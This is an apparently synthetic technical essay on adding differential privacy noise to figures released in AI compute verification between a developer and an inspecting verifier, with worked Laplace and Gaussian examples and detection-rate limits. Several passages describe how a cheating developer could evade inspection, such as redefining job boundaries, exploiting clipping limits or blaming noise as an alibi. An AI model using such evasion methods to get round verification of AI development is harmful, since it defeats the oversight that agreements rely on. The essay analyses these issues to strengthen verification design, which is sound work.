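# Differential privacy noise on AI verification results, and what it costs the verifier

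## What the verifier needs to know and what differential privacy promises the developer

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing figures computed from confidential records. The publisher adds enough random noise to each figure that the published result would have been almost as likely if any single record had been different. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) lists LinkedIn, Meta, Apple and the US Census Bureau among the organisations that use it. AI verification means checking whether an AI developer follows a rule about how it trains or runs its systems. The inspector needs figures about the developer's computing, and the developer wants those figures to reveal as little else as possible. Adding noise could limit what they reveal, but random error large enough to hide a harmless secret can also hide a violation.

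### Two parties who distrust each other

Writing on AI agreements borrows two terms from cryptography. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the party that tries to demonstrate its compliance the Prover, and the party that examines the evidence the Verifier. A Prover that holds records of its own AI computing is simply the developer. In the hardest cases, both parties are governments. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya assumes that the developer consists of a state and all its companies and wants to break the rules undetected. The paper also assumes that the verifier is just as large and wants to steal the developer's model weights, code and training data.

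The rules vary. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through a cap on the computation used in any one training run. Cankaya's examples include a list of approved models that a facility may run and a list of banned uses, such as covert influence campaigns. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, see much of the problem as the same under any rule, because the verifier still has to establish which models, data and code the developer used so that someone can run the agreed tests on them.

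*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a "training transcript" that holds the training data, the settings of the training run and the snapshots of the model saved along the way. A verifier with the full transcript could check every type of rule the paper considers. But according to the paper, the developer would probably refuse to hand over its data, weights and settings, and re-running the whole transcript to confirm it would take as much computing as the original training did.

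The openness that would demonstrate a state's compliance also makes the state feel less secure, a conflict Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that even basic facts, such as where a facility is or how much computing capacity it has, can leak other strategically sensitive information. A developer therefore can't assume that a bare total is safe to release. The verifier also learns little when a developer keeps its records closed, because honest and cheating developers have the same reasons to do so.

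### What current proposals would release

In Cankaya's system, taps on the facility's network links hash the traffic that crosses them. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing one bit of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the data. The taps send the hashes to the verifier, and the developer keeps the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap designed around a passive optical splitter, which gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives. The developer can then recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else left the building.

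A hash commits the developer to one version of the data, but it doesn't show whether the developer complied with the rules. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the developer to produce the data behind them. The data go into a sealed evaluation environment inside the developer's facility, where each side's computers re-run the workload, check it against the rules and compare verdicts. The output has a format that both sides agreed on beforehand. If the checks find no problem, it can be just the list of hashes the verifier asked about; otherwise it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

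Even this arrangement can leak a little information. The environment releases a verdict only when its computers agree, so a computer supplied by the verifier could deliberately give a wrong answer whenever the confidential data had some property of interest. From the failed release, the verifier would learn one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Cankaya proposes a budget for such faults. The two sides would agree on a tolerable rate, and anything above it would raise suspicion. The paper leaves open how large the budget should be.

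Other designs also release verdicts. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside a trusted execution environment and publishing the results to a public registry. Such an environment is a protected part of a processor that shields data from the machine's owner and can prove which code it ran. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, puts an AI auditor in such an environment, where the auditor reads the developer's private files and answers the verifier's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions leaks at most 80 bits, far too few to reconstruct a model's weights or a 256-bit key.

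A third family of proposals would release totals, or statements about totals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a second processor that signs claims about the chips' work. The system would combine those claims into a single statement that a training run stayed below some number of arithmetic operations, without revealing the exact count. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes similar reports on the quantity of compute, the data used and the deployments. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips did and then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, and its division between training models and running them (inference),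 among the things verifiers could check today or soon.

Cankaya thinks such totals are too coarse, because a verifier can learn little about whether a facility ran an unapproved model from how much computing a model's training took or what share of the facility's capacity went to training. This seems right for those two totals. The objection is weaker for the number of individual jobs that failed screening, because that number summarises the job-by-job verdicts that Cankaya wants to collect.

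A bit budget limits how much information leaves the facility, but not which information. Fourteen true-or-false questions of the form "were there more than 5,000 such jobs?" are enough to find any exact count between 0 and 10,000, and a single question could be about one customer's job. Both fit easily within Rowstron's 40 bits. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can influence the output, however many bits the output has.

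A short literature search in October 2026 found no published AI verification design that specifies differential privacy noise on the figures or verdicts it would release to a verifier of compute use or of a treaty, though so short a search could have missed one. Cankaya's working paper calls for noise only for other purposes, such as jamming covert radio signals. The nearest match is in the auditing of decision-making algorithms, where Zaccour and colleagues consider auditors who receive noised summary statistics, such as tables of a model's correct and incorrect predictions, instead of individual records. Applying differential privacy to AI verification therefore means relying on general theory that nobody seems to have tested in this setting.

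### False alarms, misses and a hypothetical facility

Suppose a facility runs 10,000 computing jobs a month and keeps one record for each. Screening inside the facility marks each record as compliant or rule-breaking. A job might break the rules by running a model that is not on the approved list, for example. The verification statistic is the number of rule-breaking jobs that month. The figures below for this hypothetical facility are calculated from formulas, not taken from a real inspection.

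A verifier who receives this number, exact or noised, has to decide whether to flag the facility. The false alarm rate, α, is the probability of flagging a developer that complied. The miss rate, β, is the probability of failing to flag a given violation, so the detection probability is 1 − β. Soundness, a term from cryptography, means that the verifier will catch a violation with high probability. It is only meaningful at a fixed false alarm rate, because a verifier who flagged everyone would catch every violation. The miss rate also depends on the size of the violation, because 500 forbidden jobs are easier to detect than 5.

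Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse under false positives if the verifier treats every technical fault as deliberate cheating. But deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off anomalies as malfunctions. Noise makes this second problem worse because the cheat can blame it for any small excess.

The miss rate the verifier can accept depends on the stakes. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: the risk of detection deters a party that wants to stay covert when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain from cheating. A detection probability just over 10 percent would therefore deter a state that stands to gain 10 units by cheating and lose 100 if caught. A threshold this low leaves some room for noise.

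### The definition

An exact count can reveal a single record. Anyone who already knows the status of 9,999 of the 10,000 jobs can work out the last one by subtraction. That much background knowledge is unusual, but the developer cannot tell what a rival intelligence service or a large customer already knows, so a guarantee that depended on their ignorance would offer little protection. Differential privacy's guarantee holds regardless of what they know.

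The definition, which goes back to Dwork and colleagues in 2006, compares what an algorithm puts out on two neighbouring datasets, or adjacent ones, as *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) calls them: two datasets that differ in one data point. For the facility, two neighbouring datasets each hold 10,000 records and agree on 9,999 of them. Let M be the randomised procedure that turns records into a released figure. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

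Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero, the inequality means that changing one record can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is about 2.72 at ε = 1. An observer might know every other record and think the remaining job is equally likely to have broken the rule or complied. At ε = 1, the released figure can move that observer's odds from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, or 73 percent confidence. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, but at ε = 0 the output would be independent of the records and therefore useless.

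The second parameter, δ, allows for outcomes in which the factor does not hold, and it has to be very small. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise released nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. On average, it would expose one of the facility's 10,000 jobs per release if δ were 1 in 10,000, and one per hundred releases if δ were 1 in a million.

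The guarantee also limits how accurately an attacker can infer from the released figure whether a particular record was in the data. The attacker can raise a false alarm or miss, as a verifier can, and ε and δ together limit how low both error rates can be. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) uses this connection to test privacy software. Its method runs such an attack, measures the two rates, α and β, and computes from them a lower bound on the software's privacy loss. The same limit hinders an honest inspector looking for one forbidden job, but not one looking for a violation spread over many jobs.

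Differential privacy protects one record at a time. This protection doesn't extend to secrets about the whole dataset, such as the facility's total computing capacity. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) points to a more general framework, Pufferfish, for such secrets.

### How much noise to add

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the statistic, the most that it can change between neighbouring datasets. For a statistic f,

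Δ = max |f(D) − f(D′)|,

where the maximum runs over all neighbouring pairs. Switching one job from compliant to rule-breaking raises the facility's count by 1, and no change to a single record can do more, so Δ = 1. It would still be 1 if the facility ran ten million jobs. This is why Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, can describe the method as a de facto standard for aggregate statistics: the noise stays the same size as the dataset grows, and so shrinks relative to it.

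The Laplace mechanism adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its density is

p(x) = (1 / 2b) × e^(−|x| / b), with scale b = Δ / ε.

To see why this works, suppose the mechanism releases the value y. The probability density of y under dataset D, divided by its density under D′, is e^((|y − f(D′)| − |y − f(D)|) / b). The difference between those two distances cannot exceed the distance between f(D) and f(D′), which is at most Δ. The ratio is therefore at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε. This bound holds for every possible y, so δ is zero.

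For the facility's count, the Laplace mechanism gives the following.

| ε | Noise scale b | 95% of draws lie within | Most an observer starting from even odds can believe about one job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | ±1 job | 95.3% |
| 1 | 1 | ±3 jobs | 73.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | ±30 jobs | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 100 | ±300 jobs | 50.2% |

The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from the normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The ratio Δ/σ, written μ, is then a convenient single measure of the privacy loss, and a larger μ means weaker protection. Normal noise cannot satisfy the definition with δ = 0. Far out in the tails, the ratio between two neighbouring bell curves grows without limit, and δ has to cover those rare outcomes. A common rule, valid for ε below 1, is

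σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

The exact relation, valid for every ε above zero, is

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε × Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With Δ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the exact relation calls for σ of about 4.2. The common rule, taken at the very edge of its range, would demand about 5.3. Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of only 1.4, so for a single count it is plainly the better choice. Gaussian noise comes into its own when the developer releases many figures, because the privacy losses then add up more slowly.

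### One noised release

Suppose 12 of the month's 10,000 jobs broke the rule, and the two parties have agreed on Laplace noise at ε = 1. The mechanism draws a random number, +1.08, and adds it to the count, so the verifier receives 13.08. If one of the 12 jobs had been compliant, the true count would have been 11, and the same release would have required a draw of +2.08. The probability densities of the two draws are 0.170 and 0.062, a ratio of 2.72, which is the limit that ε = 1 permits. The verifier therefore cannot tell with any confidence whether that particular job broke the rule, although it can be very confident that the count was not zero.

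The random draw has to stay secret, because anyone who knew it could subtract it and recover the 12. Biswas and Cormode warn that this secrecy also lets a dishonest publisher change the figure and blame the noise, which serves as "a perfect alibi".

*Auditing Private Prediction* notes that applying an arbitrary function to the output of a differentially private algorithm has no consequences for privacy, so the verifier can do anything it likes with the released figure. For any function g and set T, g(M(D)) lands in T exactly when M(D) lands in the set of values that g maps into T, and the definition of differential privacy already bounds the probability of that event. The verifier can round 13.08 to 13, replace a negative release with zero, or combine the figure with satellite images and an informer's reports. None of this extracts more about a single job from the release than the guarantee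 allows, although the informer may have other information.

A verdict computed from the released figure, here 13.08, carries the same privacy guarantee as the figure. Suppose the verifier flags the facility whenever the release exceeds 2.30. A compliant facility has a true count of zero, and Laplace noise at ε = 1 exceeds 2.30 one time in twenty, so α is 5 percent. With 12 forbidden jobs, the verifier misses the violation only if the noise is below −9.70, which happens about three times in 100,000. A verdict computed from the exact count would carry no privacy guarantee, even though it is a single bit. The guarantee also doesn't cover later queries of the records, such as a second statistic or next month's count, because each is a new release with its own privacy loss.

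## What the noise hides: choosing the protected secret

Many of a developer's trade secrets are facts about the whole dataset, such as how much computing the developer did in total, which architecture its models share, or what mix of data it trains them on. Noise just large enough to hide one record does little to hide these facts.

Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, explain that differential privacy is designed to let analysts learn global properties of a dataset without exposing individuals. The guarantee extends to groups of records, but it weakens as the group grows. Each changed record can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^ε, so noise that protects one job at ε = 1 protects a group of k jobs only at ε = k. If 1,000 of the hypothetical facility's 10,000 monthly jobs belong to one secret project, that noise protects the project only at ε = 1,000,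 which is no meaningful protection. Protecting all 1,000 jobs together at ε = 1 would take Laplace noise with a scale of 1,000, which shifts the count by more than 3,000 jobs about one time in twenty.

### Which unit to protect

The two sides have to agree on a privacy unit, the thing whose presence or value the noise hides. The smallest candidate is a chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. Hiding one chip-hour takes little noise, but that noise gives little protection to a training run of 72,000 chip-hours, because the privacy guarantee weakens as the number of units grows. A single training example is a natural unit for protecting the person who wrote the text or appears in the photograph. A rival developer probably cares less about any one document than about the training recipe, such as the proportion of code in the data.

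If the protected unit is a job, the noise hides facts about one piece of work, such as whether it broke a rule. If the unit is a customer, the noise has to hide all of that customer's jobs at once, which is harder. *Formal Privacy in Census Data* (Schmutte 2020) describes reports on the later employment of people whom universities had paid from research grants. Neighbouring datasets differ by one employee's entire employment history, so the employment and earnings figures for every year add to that person's privacy loss. Protecting customers would likewise require adding up each customer's losses across monthly inspections. The largest unit is a whole quantity, such as the facility's total compute. Any two possible totals are then neighbours, so the noise has to cover the entire range of possible totals.

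Statisticians who publish business data face a similar choice. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Disneyland Resort, which reports about 36,000 employees, apparently rounded to the nearest thousand. Adding only enough noise to hide one worker would reveal the resort's workforce far more precisely than that, but adding enough to hide the resort's presence in the data would make regional economic statistics meaningless. In an AI facility, a chip-hour corresponds to one worker and a dominant training run to the whole resort.

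The available records can also determine which secret is protected. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) tests its methods partly on US cattle inventories. Records for individual farms were not available, so the paper treats each agricultural district's total as the unit. A developer that logs work only by cluster would similarly have to protect whole clusters.

The unit matters to the verifier too, because a developer that can decide what counts as one job can lower its violation count. If it logs 500 forbidden tasks as a single job, the count rises by only 1. With the earlier noise (ε = 1) and threshold (2.30), the verifier would miss that job 86 percent of the time.

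### How far one unit can move five statistics

Once the unit is fixed, a statistic's formula determines its sensitivity. Suppose the hypothetical facility has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 720-hour month. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, the facility can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations that month.

The count of rule-breaking jobs has a sensitivity of 1 when the unit is a job. When the unit is a customer, the sensitivity is the largest number of jobs a single customer can run, which could be all 10,000 unless the agreement sets a lower limit.

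The share of compute used for training always lies between 0 and 1, so its sensitivity cannot exceed 1, but noise on that scale would swamp the figure. If the denominator is a fixed capacity C and no job may use more than c chip-hours, relabelling a job from inference to training changes the share by at most c/C. With c at 72,000, that is 0.01, but allowing for a single training run that takes half the month's capacity would raise it to 0.5. The verifier needs to know the scale of the noise to interpret the result, and anyone who knows ε, c and the scale can work out C. If the capacity is secret, the parties have to set the noise using a public lower limit on it instead.

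The definition of total training operations doesn't limit how much a single job can add to the sum. The hardware does set a limit, but it equals everything the facility could do in a month. Laplace noise scaled to that limit at ε = 1 would often exceed the total it was protecting.

A mean evaluation score over n questions, each scored from 0 to 1, changes by at most 1/n when one answer changes, so hiding a single answer takes little noise when n is large. But the developer wants to protect its model, and replacing the model can change every answer. Changing one training example could, in principle, also change every answer, so if the protected unit is a training example, the sensitivity is 1 unless the training method limits each example's influence.

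The last statistic is a mismatch rate. The verifier re-runs k logged segments of work and releases the fraction whose results differ from the log. One segment can change this fraction by up to 1/k. If a job can supply up to s of the segments, a guarantee that protects whole jobs needs a sensitivity of s/k.

| Statistic | Protected unit | Sensitivity | 95% of Laplace noise at ε = 1 lies within |
|---|---|---|---|
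| Rule-breaking jobs | One job | 1 | ±3 jobs |
| Share of compute used for training | One job of at most 72,000 chip-hours | 0.01 | ±3 percentage points |
| Total training operations | One job of any feasible size | 2.6 × 10^25 | ±7.8 × 10^25 operations |
| Mean score on 500 questions | One answer | 0.002 | ±0.6 percentage points |
| Mismatch rate over 200 segments | One segment | 0.005 | ±1.5 percentage points |

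Turning a count into a rate does not by itself reduce the error, because 1.5 percentage points over 200 segments is still three segments.

### Clipping, and the violations it removes

The usual remedy for an unbounded sum is clipping, which replaces every value above a chosen limit with the limit itself. The sensitivity of the sum then equals the limit. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and Pujol, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with four shops that employ 5, 5, 10 and 1,000 people, for a total of 1,020. A limit of 1,000 leaves the total unchanged, but at ε = 1 the noise ranges over about ±3,000. A limit of 10 reduces the noise to about ±30, but the clipped total is only 30, which omits 990 employees.

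Noise averages out over many releases, but the bias from clipping does not. Clipping also always lowers the total, which favours a developer that has exceeded a maximum. Suppose the facility clips each job at 72,000 chip-hours, or about 2.6 × 10^23 operations. A forbidden run ten times that size adds no more to the total than a run exactly at the limit, so a developer that knows the limit can put all its forbidden work into one enormous job. The facility could alert the verifier by also releasing a noised count of the jobs that reached the limit, with some extra privacy loss.

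For a cap on the size of any one training run, it would be better to release the number of runs above the cap instead of the total. That number has a sensitivity of 1 however large the runs are, as long as the agreement defines what counts as one run.

Setting the noise according to the largest job in the records avoids clipping, but it makes the scale of the noise another confidential statistic. Schmutte describes a compromise of this kind in the Opportunity Atlas, which publishes estimates of children's later earnings for small groups by race, gender and census tract. Its designers calculated how much one record could change each group's actual result, multiplied that by the group's size, and used the largest product to set the noise for every group. Schmutte notes that the method does not satisfy differential privacy, although it would if the largest product were treated as already known.

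Seeman and colleagues propose letting the privacy loss grow with the size of the record. The publisher announces a function that maps each possible record to a maximum loss, and only someone who knows a record can look up its loss. In one of their examples, an establishment with 150 employees incurs three times the loss of one with 50. A mechanism can do this by splitting large records into pieces and protecting each piece as a separate record. A training run of 720,000 chip-hours would become ten pieces of 72,000, and Gaussian noise that protects each piece at μ would protect the run at 10μ. The total has no bias because nothing is clipped, but the largest runs, which are probably the developer's most valuable secrets, get the weakest protection. Webb and colleagues object to the same feature in business statistics, because a government would find it hard to justify giving some firms strictly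 weaker guarantees than others.

### Definitions for other kinds of secret

Pufferfish privacy starts from a list of secrets instead of a privacy unit. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) sets out its three ingredients: a set of possible facts to hide, a set of pairs of those facts that an observer should not be able to tell apart, and a set Θ of probability distributions that could have generated the data. Each distribution θ in Θ represents a belief that an adversary might hold. For every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂ (which cannot both be true), every θ under which both are possible, and every set T of outputs, the mechanism must satisfy

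Pr[M(X) ∈ T | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) ∈ T | s₂, θ] + δ.

The two facts could be "the facility performed 10^25 training operations" and "the facility performed 2 × 10^25". The records X are random here, unlike in the ordinary definition, so the probabilities account for randomness in both the noise and the data. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) explains that ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which the pairs are neighbouring datasets and Θ contains every distribution.

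Zhang and colleagues describe the Wasserstein mechanism, a general way to set the noise. It computes the distribution of the statistic under each of the two secrets, measures how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other, and scales Laplace noise to the largest such distance. Comparing all the pairs of distributions usually takes too much computation. AI verification adds a political problem, because a developer and a verifier who distrust each other would have to agree on Θ, and the guarantee covers only adversaries whose beliefs are in Θ.

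Attribute privacy, defined by Zhang and colleagues, adapts Pufferfish to protect facts about a whole column of a dataset. One form hides a property of the actual records, such as the fraction of a hospital's patients who have a disease. The other hides a parameter of the process that generated the records. For AI, the secret might be the average share of code in each job's training data, and the released statistic might be the average energy use per job. If code share and energy use follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, raising the average code share by one standard deviation shifts the expected average energy use by r standard deviations. The noise required therefore grows with the strength of the correlation, from none when the two are uncorrelated to a lot when they are strongly correlated.

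These methods depend on strong assumptions. Zhang and colleagues treat the records as independent draws from one distribution, although the columns within a record may depend on each other. Their efficient mechanism for the first form works for normal or nearly normal data, and their mechanism for the second requires a map of which columns influence which. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) relaxes part of this by requiring distributions only for the sensitive properties, not for every column. Either way, independence seems a poor description of an AI facility, because thousands of jobs can belong to one project and share its architecture and data, and the developer chooses them deliberately.

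PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy also relies on a distribution, but it measures how hard it is to reconstruct the secret data. *PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a game. Someone draws a dataset from a public distribution D and runs the mechanism on it. The attacker, who knows D and the mechanism, sees the noised output and guesses the dataset. The mechanism is private if no attacker has more than a stated probability of guessing close enough to the dataset, by a definition of "close enough" that the parties set in advance.

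The advantage is that nobody has to derive a worst-case sensitivity. *PAC Privacy* (2022), which introduced the definition, sets the noise according to how much the outputs vary when the computation is run on many datasets drawn from D. For a single figure whose outputs have variance V, Gaussian noise with variance V/(2β) limits the information the release carries about the data to less than β. Suppose total training compute has a standard deviation of 10^24 operations across plausible months, and the parties set β at 0.125, or about 0.18 bits. The noise then needs a standard deviation of 2 × 10^24 operations, which is far less than the worst case in the table above.

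This saving depends on D. The attacker's success rate is an average over datasets drawn from D, so an unusual month can be much more exposed than a typical one. A month with 10^25 more operations than average would stand out by five standard deviations of the noise. That would help the verifier detect forbidden work, but it could also expose a legal run that the developer wanted to keep secret. Developers would also have a reason to exaggerate how much their work varies, because a wider D leads to more noise.

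Blowfish privacy defines what to protect with a graph instead of probability distributions. Each node is a possible value of a record, and a line joins two values if an observer should find them hard to tell apart. According to *Blowfish Privacy* (2013), the policy can also list facts that potential adversaries already know. Suppose the policy joins any two job sizes that differ by at most 100 chip-hours. The sensitivity of total chip-hours is then 100, even if a job can be arbitrarily large. Protection weakens as values get further apart in the graph. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) states that values ℓ steps apart receive a guarantee of ℓε. At ε = 0.01, an observer could hardly distinguish a job of 10,000 chip-hours from one of 10,100, but could easily distinguish it from one of 50,000, which is 400 steps away.

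A policy lowers the noise only if it lowers the sensitivity, which can sometimes fall to zero. If the lines join only records that differ in the customer's name, replacing a record with one it is joined to never changes the count of rule-breaking jobs, so the verifier can receive the exact count. Anyone who knew the status of all the other jobs could still work out the status of the last one, which this policy does not protect. Some policies would go further and protect only compliant developers.

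These definitions can't resolve a direct conflict between the rule and the secret. If an agreement limits total compute and the developer wants to hide total compute, the verifier has to check the same number the developer wants to protect. The parties can only decide how precisely the verifier may know it.

Distance-based differential privacy, also called metric privacy, is suited to this problem. It lets the guarantee weaken smoothly as two datasets move further apart. For a chosen distance d, the probability (or probability density) of any output y must satisfy

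Pr[M(D) = y] ≤ e^(d(D, D′)) × Pr[M(D′) = y].

If d is ε times the number of records that differ, this is the ordinary definition with δ = 0. If d is instead the difference between two total-compute figures divided by 10^24 operations, adding Laplace noise with a scale of 10^24 operations to the total satisfies the definition. Totals that differ by 10^24 operations are then hard to distinguish, while a tenfold larger difference is easy to detect. The mechanism doesn't require clipping or an assumed distribution, but the parties have to choose the distance d, and the definition includes no rule for choosing it.

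### Hiding the size of a business

The closest official precedent is a formal privacy definition that Haney and colleagues proposed in 2017 for US Census Bureau statistics linking workers to workplaces. In Schmutte's account, an employer's existence, industry, location and approximate size are not secret, but its exact size and the make-up of its workforce have to stay secret. An AI agreement could draw a similar line between a data centre's approximate scale and its exact compute, although even the approximate scale can be sensitive for a state.

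Ordinary differential privacy did not fit these requirements. Hiding one worker leaves the employer's size exposed, and hiding an entire employer satisfies every requirement, but in Schmutte's words "quality is atrocious". Haney and colleagues instead define two datasets as neighbours if they differ in the workforce of one employer, which has x workers in the first dataset and x′ in the second, with

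x ≤ x′ ≤ max((1 + α)x, x + 1).

At α = 0.1, an employer with 1,000 workers should be hard to distinguish from one with 1,100. The "x + 1" protects even a very small employer against a change of one worker.

Total employment is still a difficult statistic because one employer can change it by α times its own size, which Schmutte calls "essentially unbounded". But the logarithm of the total changes by at most ln(1 + α), so the log-Laplace mechanism adds noise to the logarithm and converts the result back. Under this formula, for a single employer of 1,000 at α = 0.1 and ε = 1, 95 percent of releases fall between about 750 and 1,330. Converting back also biases the result upward, here by slightly under 1 percent.

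Setting noise as a percentage of the total adds more noise than necessary when the total combines many employers. If 100 employers have 100 workers each, log-Laplace noise has a scale of about 950 workers, although neighbouring datasets differ by at most 10. Two other mechanisms in Schmutte's account add unbiased noise in proportion to the largest employer's possible change. An AI facility with thousands of similar computing jobs could benefit from this, but one dominated by a single training run could not, because that run's possible change would be almost as large as the change in the whole total.

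Webb and colleagues argue that a fixed percentage is the wrong target. Hiding the size of a 3-employee shop within 10 percent gives a range of 2.7 to 3.3, which hides nothing, while hiding Disneyland's 36,000 employees within 10 percent seems to give more protection than it needs. They prefer to treat two sizes as close when their square roots differ by at most a constant γ. With γ = 0.5, the shop's range becomes 1.5 to 5 and Disneyland's becomes roughly 35,810 to 36,190. At μ = 1, their variance formulas give a standard deviation of about 190 employees for Disneyland, compared with about 3,600 under the percentage rule.

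The application is the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds about 60 percent of roughly 3.6 million figures to protect employers. Noise looks more attractive when the alternative is no figure, and a developer that distrusts its inspector would also be likely to provide none.

The square-root rule may not suit compute. With γ = 0.5 it would hide a total of 7.2 million chip-hours only to within about 2,700, or 0.04 percent, and the percentage would change if the parties measured compute in operations without also changing γ. Webb and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that outsiders can already estimate an employer's size from a sample survey, with an error that grows with the square root of that size. An estimate of a data centre's compute from its power supply is more likely to be off by a fixed percentage. That favours the percentage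 rule for total compute, although a range as wide as a factor of two would make it very hard for the verifier to detect a large overrun.

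## How large a violation must be before one noised inspection can catch it

Differential privacy limits how low an attacker's error rates can be, and the same limit applies to a verifier deciding whether to flag a facility. Anyone who knows ε can therefore calculate the best possible detection rate for a violation of a given size, and from that the smallest violation a single inspection can reliably catch.

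The detection rates below are new calculations using the published formulas, which were not written for AI inspections. They assume that the facility's internal screening covers every job and marks each one correctly, so that noise is the only source of error.

### One forbidden job

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* derives the limit in a few lines, and the same steps work for the 2013 paper's attacker and for a verifier. Take two versions of the month's records. In D, all 10,000 jobs comply. In D′, one of them breaks the rule. The verifier flags the facility whenever the release falls in some set S, such as all values above a threshold. The false alarm rate α is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S], and the detection probability 1 − β is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. With δ = 0, the definition of differential privacy says directly that

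1 − β ≤ e^ε × α.

The definition also applies to the releases outside S, which lead to no flag, and it holds with the two datasets in either order. The compliant facility escapes a flag with probability 1 − α and the violating one with probability β, so 1 − α ≤ e^ε × β. This is the same as

1 − β ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − α).

Both inequalities must hold, so the smaller right-hand side is the limit. At ε = 1 and α = 1 percent, the right-hand sides are 2.7 percent and 63.6 percent, so a verifier can catch a single forbidden job at most 2.7 percent of the time. Flagging one month in a hundred at random would catch it 1 percent of the time. To catch it 95 percent of the time, the verifier would have to flag at least 86 percent of compliant months.

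Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved that no test's probability of detection can exceed e^ε × α. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that a mechanism is differentially private if and only if both inequalities hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S. A developer therefore can't offer this guarantee without also imposing the limit on the verifier. Allowing a positive δ raises the limit by at most δ, so a δ of one in a million barely changes the 2.7 percent.

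### Why better analysis does not help

The limit holds for every set S, so it covers every way of turning the release into a verdict, including a classifier trained on millions of simulated releases. Kairouz and colleagues show that the limit also covers verdicts that depend partly on a coin flip.

*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) describes the tester behind this theory as someone who sees the release and knows exactly how likely each release is under both datasets. For the count of forbidden jobs, this fairly describes the verifier, who needs to know only the noise distribution and that a compliant facility has a count of zero. But for a statistic such as the share of compute used for training, the verifier wouldn't know the honest value in advance, so its real detection rate would probably be lower than the limit.

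Switching to another variant of differential privacy doesn't remove the problem either. Su requires that a privacy definition compare the output distributions on neighbouring datasets, and that processing the output never weaken the guarantee. Any definition that meets both requirements depends only on the trade-off function, a curve that gives the lowest achievable miss rate for each false alarm rate. The variants summarise this curve in different ways.

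Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses*, reach a similar conclusion for mechanisms that release only a yes-or-no verdict. The probabilities of a flag and of no flag may each change by at most a factor of e^ε between neighbouring datasets. They note that for such outputs, this condition is essentially equivalent to all the other commonly studied notions of privacy. The limit therefore still applies when the verifier receives a verdict instead of a figure.

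To do better than the limit, the verifier needs evidence from outside the release or further inspections.

### Violations spread over many jobs

A dataset with k forbidden jobs is k steps away from a compliant one, so the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), as it did for the secret project of 1,000 jobs. The detection probability then satisfies

1 − β ≤ min{ e^(kε) × α, 1 − e^(−kε) × (1 − α) }.

This extension to several records is called group privacy. For 95 percent detection at α = 1 percent, kε must be at least ln(0.95/0.01), or 4.55. At ε = 1, a violation would have to include at least five forbidden jobs for the verifier to detect it at that rate.

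The formula is correct but too optimistic for the verifier, because it multiplies all k factors together without requiring both inequalities to hold at every step. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) give the exact version in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, which applies the one-record limit k times in a row, and prove that it cannot be improved in general. While the detection probability is low, each additional forbidden job can multiply it by at most e^ε. Once it passes 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27 percent at ε = 1, the other inequality becomes the tighter limit, and each additional job can divide the miss rate by at most e^ε.

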